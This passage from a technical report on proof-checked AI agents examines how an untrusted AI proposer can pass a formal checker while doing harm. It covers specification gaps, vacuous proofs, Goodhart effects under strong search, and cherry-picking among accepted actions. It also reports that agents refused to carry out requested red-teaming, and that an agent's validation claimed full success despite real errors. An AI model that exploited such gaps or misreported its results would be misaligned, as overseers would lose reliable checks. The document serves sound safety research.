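The auditors never saw the model's fixes, but their verdicts matched the outcomes fairly well. They rejected the model's specification 92.3% of the time when its fix had failed and 50.5% of the time when its fix had succeeded. A working program is therefore weak evidence of a sound specification, since the auditors considered the specification defective in about half of the successful cases.

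### Searching for wrong solutions that pass

A person can check a specification by reading it and asking whether it describes the intended behavior. A harder test is to try to write a program that meets the specification but is plainly wrong.

In one of the Python problems, a chart's edges were cut off because the software computed the wrong boundary for the plotted points. If the specification required only that the boundary enclose every point, a program that always returned an enormous rectangle would pass. Ma and colleagues' specification rules this out by also requiring each side of the rectangle to touch a point. Finding a wrong program that passes proves that a specification has a gap, but failing to find one does not prove that there is no gap.

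The researchers first checked that the verifier rejected the original faulty code, which it did in all 1,709 cases. They also altered correct programs by changing one operator at a time, for instance turning "less than" into "greater than". Of the 25,457 altered programs, 211 still passed verification. Some of these passes are harmless, because a good specification leaves irrelevant details open.

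Finally, they had AI auditors attack the specifications without seeing the human programmers' fix. The strength auditor had to write a program that the verifier would accept but a reader of the report would call wrong. The faithfulness auditor had to describe a concrete situation in which the specification demanded something the report didn't ask for or permitted something the report forbade. The auditors examined 3,002 specifications, which covered the 500 reports and most of a second set of 266 larger tasks, with up to four specification languages per report or task.

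| Audit | No fault found | Fault found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
| Faithfulness | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |

The strength counts add up to 3,001, one short of the stated total. The published set includes none of the four specifications with a fault or an inconclusive result.

Ma and colleagues say these counts are close to zero "by construction", because whenever an attack succeeded during development, they sent the specification back for revision and attacked it again. The final counts show that a particular auditor with a particular budget had stopped finding successful attacks, not that the specifications have an error rate near zero.

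The strength of this evidence depends on how reliably the auditor finds gaps. Let g be the share of specifications that still have a gap, and let d be the chance that the auditor finds a gap in such a specification. The expected number of findings is 3,002 × g × d. If g × d were above about 0.1%, the chance of finding nothing would be below 5%. At that threshold, g could be at most about 0.11% if the auditor catches 90% of the remaining gaps, but as high as 10% if it catches only 1%. Revision lowers d because it removes only the gaps that this auditor can find.

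The researchers couldn't measure d on the finished specifications, so they tested the audit on specifications that models wrote during the evaluation, and it rejected between a third and two thirds of them. Three separate verdicts from a stronger model agreed closely on faithfulness, scoring 0.861 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weak evidence, because three runs of one model can share a mistake. The hidden tests provide better evidence, since the odds that a fix worked were 13.5 times as high when the specification had passed the audit. This shows that AI auditors can detect the large omissions common in first drafts, but not that they can detect what remains after many rounds of revision. Models also wrote the specifications, so the auditor may miss the same considerations as the writer. People inspected some of the results by hand and found no fault, but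 there were far too many to inspect them all.

*Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which a new attacker found what earlier tests had missed. The paper's system simplifies programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. Much like in a proof-checked agent, an untrusted optimizer proposes a change, and a trusted checker accepts it only after confirming a fixed list of conditions under which a player would see no difference.

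Suppose a program moves a character to the center of the screen and immediately moves it somewhere else. The first move is invisible, so an optimizer may delete it. But the deletion changes what the player sees if the character is drawing a line as it moves, or if the program copies the character between the two moves. Si and Zhang proved in Lean, a program for checking proofs, that deleting such a step is safe if nothing observes the intermediate state. To apply the theorem, the checker has to recognize everything that observes that state.

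An independent audit found that the checker had at first accepted eight harmful changes, each because it did not account for some way a player could notice the difference. After repairs, the checker accepted none of 4,278 deliberately corrupted changes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the kinds of corruption that Si and Zhang thought to include, and the earlier test suites for individual kinds of change had missed all eight harmful changes.

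### A theorem that states only soundness

A specification can be correct and still leave most of a program's behavior open. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example from software that checks the answers of solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical formulas. Anyone can check a solution directly, but not a claim that none exists, so the solver supports that claim with a certificate, which is a proof that a separate checker can verify. In Philipp's project, AI agents wrote these checkers and proved them sound. A human reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the generated code or proofs.

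For one of the checkers, the theorem has this form:

accept(f, c) ⇒ f has no solution

Here f is a formula and c is its certificate. The theorem guarantees only that if the checker accepts c, f has no solution. It doesn't restrict when the checker can reject, so a program that rejected every certificate would satisfy it.

Suppose there are 20 valid certificates. The theorem allows the checker to accept or reject each one, so it permits 2²⁰ patterns of verdicts, about a million. A completeness theorem would permit only one, because it would require the checker to accept every valid certificate. Philipp omitted completeness on purpose, because a wrongful rejection makes the checker less useful but never leads anyone to believe something false. In his project, only 14 worked examples and a set of benchmarks specify when the checker must accept a certificate.

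The theorem also covers only the program's verdict, not what else the program does while it runs, and a completeness theorem wouldn't change that. Whoever writes the program decides what happens in every case the theorem leaves open, and a valid proof is no evidence about those decisions. Philipp concludes that only a review of the specification itself can close this kind of gap. He built no example, but his argument follows from the form of the theorem alone.

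The project's agents wrote a formal definition of an intermediate language that a verification tool uses. Four of the definition's six independent reviews found real errors, although the agents' own validation program had reported full success in every round. In one round, a reviewer constructed a false claim that the system certified as true.

Philipp says he can't tell honest mistakes from attempts to game the checks in his data. His deliberate search for weaknesses was limited. He first asked AI agents to attack the system freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. He then planted defects from a fixed list. The verified checker rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that enforced the project's rules had six holes, which he repaired. As he notes, a fixed list can't reveal an attack nobody has thought of. Nearly all the agents were the same model, so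 they may miss the same errors when reviewing one another.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

In mathematics, the statement of a theorem serves as the specification. Before a machine can check a proof, someone must write the statement in a formal language, and a small mistake can completely change its meaning.

The twin prime conjecture is the unproven claim that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One correct way to formalize it is "for every number N, there is a prime p such that p > N and p + 2 is prime." Suppose someone mistakenly writes "if p > N, then p + 2 is prime" instead of "p > N and p + 2 is prime." The new statement has a one-line proof using p = 3, because 5 is prime and the "if … then" part is therefore true whatever N is. A proof checker would correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture. An automated prover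 can find such a proof without any bad intent, because it searches for any proof of the statement it is given, and a mistaken statement sometimes has a very short one.

Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) report some rates for statements of this kind in *TLA-Verus*. They collected 16,459 pairs, each containing a formal description of a software system and a property it should have, and translated them into the language of the verification tool Verus so that AI agents could try to prove them. They translated the pairs twice, once with a conventional program and once with language models.

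The conventional program produced 6,070 translations, of which 145 (2.4%) were trivial or vacuous: Verus accepted them with an empty proof. The language models judged 13,608 pairs provable, and 1,235 of those translations (9.1%) were trivial or vacuous. Strelbytska and colleagues filtered these out. Without the filter, a count of accepted proofs would have included 1,235 successes that required no work from the prover.

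Not all of these are errors. Many of the properties require a variable to always hold the right type of value, which a strictly typed language like that of Verus may guarantee automatically. The 9.1% is best read as the share of statements worth rechecking.

The language models judged another 2,851 pairs (17%) unprovable. Some properties in such collections are false, but more often, according to the paper, their truth depends on an assumption that the author never wrote down. These verdicts can also be wrong. In one run, the proving agent claimed that a property was false, then proved it after a second agent rejected the claim.

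A solver can also misread a correct statement. Philipp found this in Sundance, a solver designed for program verification. Scripts for such solvers can add an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later, but Sundance ignored the withdrawals. For a script whose only contradiction involved a withdrawn assumption, it reported a contradiction and wrote a proof, which a verified checker accepted. The proof was valid, but for a different problem from the one in the script. Philipp's own checkers for such scripts guard against this by reading the original input.

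Even published standards contain such mistakes. Read literally, one definition in the standard language for such solvers disagrees with a leading solver's behavior on 12,867 inputs. Philipp's agents formalized the evidently intended meaning instead.

All these rates come from software, so they don't show how often AI provers prove misstated theorems in pure mathematics, where statements may be shorter and specialists can read them. A one-line proof of a misstated twin prime conjecture would immediately raise suspicion, but a proof of an obscure lemma that was just as badly misstated might not.

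### From programs to physical actions

Programs are easier to specify than physical actions, partly because people can compare a formal model of a program with the program itself as often as they like. Ma and colleagues tested their models against the actual Python code on more than 187 million inputs, far more tests than anyone could run on a working grid.

The researchers' specifications also describe only the values that a function returns. They could not build formal specifications for 22 of the 266 larger tasks, because the required change didn't affect any returned value. Most of those changes only renamed or moved code, but some concerned side effects, which are things a program does besides returning a value. The researchers also rejected candidates whose only visible effect was an irreversible change outside the program, since their specification languages can't express such changes.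 An instruction to open a valve has only side effects, so its specification needs a model of the pipes, the kind of world model that the grid example required.

In the distributed systems, most of the bugs were where proved code met the operating system and the network, both of which people designed and documented. A grid controller's effect on its customers also depends on sensors, breakers, weather and people, so false assumptions are probably at least as common there. The software studies give no rate for them.

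These studies also contain little evidence about deliberate searches for gaps. The auditors who ran such searches wanted to repair what they found, and they had limited budgets or a fixed list of attacks. None of the studies tested a capable proposer that stood to gain from a gap and was free to choose what to submit.

The usual measure, the share of altered programs that pass, is misleading for such a proposer. When Ma and colleagues altered single operators, that share was about 0.8%, but 137 of the 2,133 specifications they tested this way, about 6%, accepted at least one altered program. If mistakes arise at random, the 0.8% indicates how often one will pass. A proposer that can test its ideas before submitting anything needs only one that works, so the 6% is more relevant, though it covers only changes to a single operator.

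## What strong search does to a threshold

A proposer that tests thousands of ideas before submitting one will find gaps that random trials miss. The damage depends on the gap and on how hard the proposer has to search to pass. This effect is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

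A threshold criterion escapes the law when the threshold is easy and the search is short, because a proposer gains nothing by scoring above the required level. This protection can fail badly when the threshold is hard or the search continues after finding something that passes.

### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model someone who has a goal but can act only on a proxy for it, and who permits every state of the world whose proxy value reaches a threshold. A proof-checked agent has the same form, with the formal score as the proxy. They distinguish four ways in which the proxy and the goal can come apart:

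- **Regressional Goodhart:** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal Goodhart:** Selection leads to unusual cases in which the ordinary relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, for example, so its readings no longer predict damage in the usual way.
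- **Causal Goodhart:** Someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. A teacher who changes students' grades doesn't teach them anything.
- **Adversarial Goodhart:** Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy. In a well-known story from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

Several kinds of Goodhart failure can occur at once, and a hostile proposer could use any of them. Extremal Goodhart matters most here because strong search can cause it even when the proposer isn't hostile.

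Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions of extremal Goodhart. In one, the designers have simplified a relation that holds everywhere, and the simplification is accurate only in the region they observed, as with the polynomial approximations in some grid models. In the other, the relation itself changes at some boundary, as with the wind gauge. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says that extremal Goodhart often occurs with little or no warning.

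### What a proof removes

Choosing the highest-scoring option can go wrong partly because scores are usually estimates. Suppose 1,000 actions all have a true score of 0, and the designers estimate each score with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest estimate will be about 3.2, but the action behind it is still worth 0. This overestimation is called the optimizer's curse, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) calls its combination with Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse".

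A proof removes the estimation error. If the checker accepts a proof that an action scores at least 4, the action does score at least 4 relative to the world model, however many actions the proposer tried first. But the formal score can still differ from what the designers wanted. Write

S = V + E

where S is the formal score, V is the action's value according to the intended goal, and E is the gap between them. E includes the effects of omitted attributes, false axioms and short time horizons. A proof that S ≥ 4 is a proof that V + E ≥ 4, and it contains no information about how the total divides between V and E.

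### Normal and heavy-tailed gaps

Suppose that V and E are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent accepts an action when S ≥ t, and we assume for simplicity that the proposer can supply a proof for every such action. What is the expected value of a random accepted action when t = 4?

The sum of the two variables is normal with variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and a score of 4 is 2.83 standard deviations above average. About 0.234% of actions score that high, or 1 in 428. Their average score is 4.42. V and E contribute equally on average, because they have the same distribution, so the expected V is 2.21. In general, the average of V among accepted actions is

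φ(t/√2) / (√2 × (1 − Φ(t/√2)))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the fraction of the distribution below it.

The average score is twice the average value, which is regressional Goodhart, but the designers still get something much better than average. They would do even better with a higher threshold.

The result changes if large gaps are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose V is unchanged, but E follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep its mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1. This distribution has a heavy tail, so the chance that E exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x³.

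| Threshold t | Normal gap: share passing | Normal gap: average V | Heavy-tailed gap: share passing | Heavy-tailed gap: average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 13 | 1.32 | 1 in 16 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 1 in 428 | 2.21 | 1 in 203 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1 in 91,000 | 3.15 | 1 in 880 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 5.10 | 1 in 4,500 | 0.31 |

With the heavy-tailed gap, the average value peaks at a threshold between 2 and 3 and then falls back toward 0. At t = 20 it is about 0.15.

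This happens because a high score can arise in different ways. When the value V and the gap E are both normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from about 5 of each. When the gap is heavy-tailed, E alone exceeds 10 about once in 4,800 actions, while V and E both exceed 5 only about once in two billion. Almost every action that scores 10 therefore has a very large gap and an ordinary value.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result. They assume that V and E are independent, that V has a finite average, and that E is subexponential, which roughly means that when the sum of two draws is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. They also assume that V's tail is lighter than E's by more than a factor of t. Then, as t rises, the average V of accepted actions returns to the average V of all actions. If instead E's tail falls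 faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, they prove that the average V of accepted actions grows without limit. They note that accepting everything above a threshold could model an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions.

Many utility functions have an upper limit, such as the share of seedlings that survive in the greenhouse. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers that case, again with an independent gap. With a normal gap, value approaches its maximum as the selected score rises. With a Laplace gap, whose tail falls exponentially, value levels off between its average and its maximum, and with heavier tails it returns to the average.

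A commenter on *when is goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that preceded the paper, questioned the word "catastrophic", objecting that a return to the average isn't very bad because everyone started there before optimizing. The reply was that the word came from "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that how bad an average outcome is depends on what one averages over. A random action by a weak machine may do nothing, but a random plan from a very capable one may leave the world in a random state. For a proof-checked agent, the average is over the actions that the proposer considers, and their average value could be far below that of the fallback.

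### When the gap depends on the value

Independence is the weakest assumption in these results, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real cases seem to violate it. Commenters on the blog post objected that a proxy usually fails because it behaves differently in different domains. For instance, smiles normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than real ones, and that kind of gap isn't random noise added to the value.

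If V and E are both normal but correlated, the arithmetic is still simple. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that for high thresholds the average V of accepted actions is about

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of V, b the variance of E, and c their covariance, which is negative if the gap tends to be large when value is low. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that the result is positive.

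Without that assumption, selection can do harm even when nothing has a heavy tail. Suppose V has variance 1, E has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The variance of S is still 2, so as many actions pass as before, 1 in 428 at t = 4. But the multiplier is now −0.25, and the average V of the accepted actions is −1.10 instead of 2.21. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart. Omitted attributes can produce this negative correlation, because an action can raise its score by using up something the designers value but left out of the score.

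Kwa and colleagues give a subtler example. Let V be standard normal, and let the gap be normal with standard deviation 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. If the gap always had standard deviation 2, average value would grow without limit as the threshold rose. Here it does not, even though the scores of the best actions are now exact, because very high scores come almost entirely from actions with V between −1 and 1, the only ones that can have a large gap. (The paper gives the limit of average value as 0, but it is 1, since among those actions a higher V makes it easier to reach the threshold.) Scoring the best actions accurately is not enough if ordinary ones can receive very high scores by mistake.

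*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls a Goodhart effect weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case with a heavy-tailed gap that tends to be larger when value is lower. As the threshold rises, value falls to its minimum instead of its average. Value falls faster in their example when the tail is lighter, so the tail's shape alone doesn't reliably predict the effect of optimization once value and gap are related. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for a normally distributed gap. If the gap's spread is greatest for low-value actions, strong selection leaves value below its average.

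The available measurements come from reward models, which are trained to predict how people would rate an AI system's output. Kwa and colleagues examined one small and one medium-sized model and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. Although this seems reassuring, they note that in earlier experiments, optimizing against such models eventually lowered quality. They suspect this happens because error and value depend on each other.

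Gui and colleagues' data support this suspicion. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks. In 6 of the 65 model-task pairs, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than answers overall, and all six pairs involved the same programming task. With one model, Starling-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one reduced the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Starling-7B belongs to the same family as one of the models that Kwa and colleagues had found consistent with light tails.

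Failures were uncommon but large. A reward model's errors come from its training, whereas the gap in a proof-checked agent comes from what the designers wrote or left out. The measurements show that harmful dependence can arise in practice, but not how often it does so under formal criteria.

### A sudden turn

In the smooth examples, average value changes gradually, so designers who raised the threshold step by step might notice the decline and stop. Extremal Goodhart can be much more abrupt. In the example with independent normal variables, suppose that one action in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the world model, and that each such action has a formal score of 10 and a true value of −5.

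| Threshold t | Average V without the flaw | Average V with the flaw | Flawed share of accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.31 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2.21 | 1.91 | 4% |
| 6 | 3.15 | −4.19 | 90% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 improves the average, but that trend can't be used to predict what happens at 6, where almost no ordinary actions pass. A proposer that draws actions at random needs about 91,000 draws to find an ordinary action that passes, but only about 10,000 to find a flawed one that does.

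Small-scale testing would probably miss this. A sample of 100 actions has a 1% chance of containing a flawed one. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for a search that takes the highest-scoring of N options. If two situations differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, the search's expected values in the two differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N times the range of possible values. With δ at one in 10,000, the difference is at most 1% of the range for N = 100, but it can reach 63% for N = 10,000. They conclude that a rising curve is no evidence about searches larger than those tested.

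In one of their simulations, for example, the gap followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal. In theory, selection on it must eventually bring value back to the average, but value was still rising at N = 512, the largest search they ran.

### Three searches over the same threshold

All the averages so far are for a random accepted action, which is what a proposer submits if it draws actions at random and stops at the first one that passes. If a fraction p of actions pass, this proposer applies log2(1/p) bits of optimization pressure. That is one bit when half of all actions pass, and one more each time p halves. At t = 4, the pressure is 8.7 bits with the normal gap and 7.7 with the heavy-tailed one. At t = 10, it is 40.2 and 12.1. Heavy tails make high scores easier to find, but those scores come mostly from the gap.

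The checker would also accept the results of other searches. A proposer could examine a million actions and submit the one with the highest score, even though any score above 4 would pass. This applies about 20 bits of pressure. Or it could submit the passing action that ranks best by some unrelated measure, such as having the shortest description.

| Search, with t = 4 | Average V, normal gap | Average V, heavy-tailed gap |
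|---|---|---|
| Submit the first action that passes | 2.21 | 0.99 |
| Submit the highest-scoring of a million | 3.44 | 0.06 |
| Submit the best by an unrelated measure, among those that pass | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Maximizing the score helps if the gap is normally distributed. If the gap has a heavy tail, maximizing loses nearly all the benefit, and the winning action typically has a score of about 70 but an ordinary value. In both cases, the checker confirms that the score is at least 4, which would also be true if the proposer had stopped at the first success.

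Maximizing a measure unrelated to V and E amounts to a random choice among the accepted actions, so it does no harm by itself. Harm comes from maximizing a measure connected to either one. For example, a proposer that picked the least valuable accepted action out of a million would typically reach a V of about −0.3 with the normal gap and −3.0 with the heavy-tailed one.

Limiting the number of attempts limits the damage in some cases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) compares taking the best of n samples with training a model under a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues had shown that, with heavy tails, a model trained under this penalty can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while barely moving. Taking the best of a limited number of samples prevents this severe failure. The result assumes that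 extreme rewards become rare faster than any power law, so it doesn't cover a gap like the heavy-tailed one in the table. Limiting attempts also requires someone to count them, but the checker in a proof-checked agent receives only one action and its proof.

### Satisficing and edge instantiation

Aiming for "good enough", which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, is a much older idea than proof-checked agents. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) gives two reasons for it: the objective may be poorly defined, or finding the best option may take too many resources. The first reason applies to a formal criterion with a specification gap. It seems sensible for designers not to ask for extreme scores if they don't trust the score in that range.

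The argument for thresholds is strongest when few actions fail and the proposer stops early. At t = 0, half of all actions pass, and the average V of an accepted action is 0.56 with the normal gap and 0.64 with the heavy-tailed gap. The two cases are still almost the same at t = 2. A search that applies only a few bits of pressure rarely reaches the region where tails matter. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification to have an upper limit for similar reasons.

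That reasoning assumes the search stops once it finds an action that passes. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) defines satisficing, in the standard way, as exploring until one finds an action above the aspiration level, then stopping and keeping to that action. A proof-checked agent can test whether an action passes, but the rule for when to stop would have to be inside the untrusted proposer.

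Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument that thresholds are not enough in *Edge instantiation*. He uses the term for the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to be so extreme that it no longer resembles what people had in mind. For example, a machine asked to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because more water scores higher. Setting utility to 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise removes the reward for extra water, but a machine that maximizes expected utility would still prefer a 99.99% chance of success to 99.9%, so it might build copies of itself to keep refilling the cauldron.

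A threshold on expected utility removes that incentive, since a machine that needs only 0.999 has no reason to seek 0.9999. Yudkowsky replies that flooding the room also scores above 0.999, so it remains acceptable, and that a single maximizing step anywhere in the process can select it. For instance, an algorithm that suggests solutions might minimize its own use of disk space and select flooding because it takes less code. In a proof-checked agent, the proposer suggests every solution, so any maximizing step inside it could select a solution like flooding.

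Yudkowsky adds that a satisficing machine might reach its threshold by building a machine that maximizes. Soares's criterion also permits this. If the proposer can prove that running a maximizer gives at least as much expected utility as the fallback, the checker will accept the maximizer, and the optimization will happen after the check.

These arguments show that a threshold allows extreme actions, not that a proposer will choose them. If most of the accepted actions are harmless and the proposer picks among them roughly at random, the result will usually be harmless. Yudkowsky expects some step in an advanced system to rank solutions in a way that favors extreme ones, though he presents this as a hypothesis. He describes the problem as resistant to simple fixes but not unsolvable.

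*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent designed not to maximize. The agent tries to bring the expected value of each of several measures into a target set, then chooses among the policies that do so using separate criteria for performance and safety. Unlike a threshold, a target set can exclude scores that are too high. In the heavy-tailed example, accepting only scores between 4 and 5 raises the average V of a random accepted action from 0.99 to 1.20. It also blocks the action with a score of 70, so a proposer that maximizes the score can do much less damage. But a proposer can still maximize something else within the band, and the band gives no protection against a low-value action that happens to score 4.5.

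### How high to set the threshold

A high threshold lets fewer actions through than a low one, but it takes more search to meet, and only unusual actions can meet it. The outcome can be very different for the two kinds of gap. Out of every million actions, the following numbers pass, and some of those have a below-average V.

| Threshold t | Normal gap: pass | Of these, below average | Heavy-tailed gap: pass | Of these, below average |
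|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78,650 | 3,090 (4%) | 62,700 | 5,000 (8%) |
| 4 | 2,340 | 3 (0.1%) | 4,920 | 990 (20%) |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | 1,140 | 340 (30%) |

With the normal gap, a stricter threshold reduces both the number of bad actions accepted and the chance that a random accepted action is bad, though it requires more search. With the heavy-tailed gap, it still reduces the number but increases the chance. Which effect matters more depends on the proposer. The chance matters more if the proposer picks at random from the accepted actions, but a proposer that searches for a bad action needs only one to exist.

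The greenhouse shows the same conflict with only five actions. At the original threshold of 0.50, four actions pass, including the one that takes the village's water. If the designers raised the threshold to 0.85 to be safer, the roof vents, which score 0.80, would fail, and diverting the water would be the only action that passes. The higher threshold would force the outcome the designers most wanted to avoid, because the action with the highest score also has the largest gap.

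In Soares's criterion, the designers set the threshold by choosing the fallback. Doing nothing may be easy to beat, but if the fallback is a good controller that engineers have tuned for years, few actions will provably do as well, and those that do may rely on something unusual. A better fallback raises the guaranteed score, but passing then takes more optimization pressure.

The grid criterion has a similar problem with its failure probability δ. A smaller δ means a proposer needs a larger safety margin for its proof, and disconnecting a city in advance may be one of the few ways to get it. A weak proposer might find no action it can prove acceptable, so the system would keep using the fallback, and the designers would see these strange actions only after they installed a stronger proposer.

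Marklund and colleagues prove that pursuing a proxy in moderation can be worthwhile, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In their model, an agent starts from the policies that are best for someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true goal, and it incurs a penalty for moving away from them. A parameter λ sets how strongly the agent pursues the proxy relative to the penalty. If the starting policies are not all equally good in reality, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better than those policies, even when the proxy can carry only a little information about the true goal.

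The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it gives no method for finding them. To find the best threshold in the heavy-tailed example, the designers would have to know how V changes as t rises. They could not learn this from the formal scores, because the same distribution of scores can come from a gap that leaves V at 2.21 or from one that leaves it at −1.10. They would have to judge accepted actions by the intended goal, using a sample large enough to include the rare ones that a stronger proposer will find.

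## Choosing among actions that all pass

If the threshold is easy to meet, the proposer doesn't have to search among extreme actions to find one that passes. But more actions also pass, and the proposer chooses which of them the agent carries out.

Let V(a) be the value of an action a according to the intended goal, and let W(a) be its value by whatever standard the proposer uses. W could be a goal, or a side effect of training such as a preference for short programs. The proposer submits the action a* that has the highest W in the accepted set. Designers who know nothing about W can be sure only that

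V(a*) ≥ min V(a), taken over all a in the accepted set

No stronger guarantee holds in general, because W might rank the actions in exactly the opposite order from V. The minimum can't exceed the fallback's intended value, since the fallback passes under Soares's criterion. Under any other criterion, the proposer can still trigger the fallback by sending nothing.

Economists call this kind of arrangement delegated choice. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) describes a principal who can't pay an agent and decides in advance which proposals to accept. The agent, who is better informed, then selects one of them. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) evaluates such rules against the worst-case agent, a standard as cautious as taking the minimum over the accepted set.

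Four actions pass in the greenhouse. Suppose the designers value each one at the share of seedlings that survive, minus 2 if the village loses its water.

| Action | Formal score U | Intended value V | Electricity saved | Soil moisture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vents as they are (fallback) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| Open one vent | 0.55 | 0.55 | 4 | 2 |
| Open all the roof vents | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
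| Divert the village's water | 0.90 | −1.10 | 0 | 9 |

A proposer that shares the designers' goal opens the roof vents, for a value of 0.80. One that saves electricity leaves the vents alone, for 0.50. One that prefers moist soil and one that maximizes the number of surviving seedlings both divert the water, for −1.10. All four submit valid proofs, and none has to be hostile to the village.

In *Towards Selection as Power*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) describe the same problem in AI systems for finance. They call it "cosmetic alignment" when every option a system presents passes the rules but the outcomes drift systematically from what the principal intended. They argue that in many regulated fields with irreversible actions, control over the options is often a larger risk than poor reasoning or wrong objectives.

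### Good on average, bad when chosen

Designers who sample the accepted set and find that most of its members are good can't conclude that the proposer's choice will probably be good too. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives a simple example. A proposer sees K policies and submits one to a responder, who can approve it or keep the status quo. A policy with characteristic x is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, while the status quo is worth 0 to both. Each x is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1.

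A random policy is therefore worth 1 to the responder on average, and about 86% of policies benefit both sides. But if the responder approves everything, the proposer submits the policy with the largest x, which averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

| Policies to choose from (K) | Responder's average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | −0.08 |
| 8 | −0.72 |
| 1,000 | −5.49 |

With four policies to choose from, the responder already does worse than under the status quo. The example is harsh in one respect, because the responder loses whatever the proposer gains from a larger x.

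A responder who can't evaluate a proposal may reject it out of suspicion. Suppose there are eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder can tell what a proposal is worth. In equilibrium, the proposer submits a mutually beneficial policy about 84% of the time, but a responder who can't evaluate it approves only about 17% of the time. This suspicion protects the responder from bad policies but also blocks many good ones. A proof checker approves any action with a valid proof, so the agent keeps the good actions that a wary person would have rejected, but it has no protection against the proposer's choice among the actions that pass.

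### The proposer as agenda setter

Political scientists have studied a similar division of power since the 1970s. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local referendums on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a budget fixed by law takes effect. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass.

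The setter resembles the proposer, the voters resemble the checker, and the legal default resembles the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal wrote about elections, and the analogy to machines is this report's.

Suppose a single voter decides the outcome, the voter's ideal budget is $50 million, and their utility falls with the square of the distance from it. If the default budget is $40 million, the voter accepts any budget from $40 million to $60 million, because each is at least as close to the ideal as the default is.

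| Default budget ($ million) | Budgets that pass | Setter's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 only | 50 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 |
| 30 | 30 to 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 10 to 90 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |

As the default gets worse, the range of budgets that pass gets wider. In the last row, the voter approves twice the ideal amount because the alternative is no schools. In every row, the approved budget is worth exactly as much to the voter as the default, so the setter has taken all the benefit that a better proposal could have brought.

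The same numbers apply to a proof-checked agent that controls a flow of water, with a formal utility of −(x − 50)² for a flow of x. The proposer can bring about any flow from 40 to 60 if the fallback flow is 40, and any flow from 0 to 100 if the fallback is 0. This is true even if the formula matches the intended goal exactly.

Romer and Rosenthal proved the general result for many voters. If every voter finds one default at least as good as another, some find it better, and the setter can pass a proposal against either, the approved budget is no larger under the better default. They pointed to school districts in Oregon, where the default depended on a district's 1916 spending and was often zero. They predicted, but had not yet tested, that districts with a low default would spend more than similar districts with a high one. They also warned that "zero-base budgeting", which resets a program's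 budget to zero until legislators renew it, might strengthen the agencies it was meant to control.

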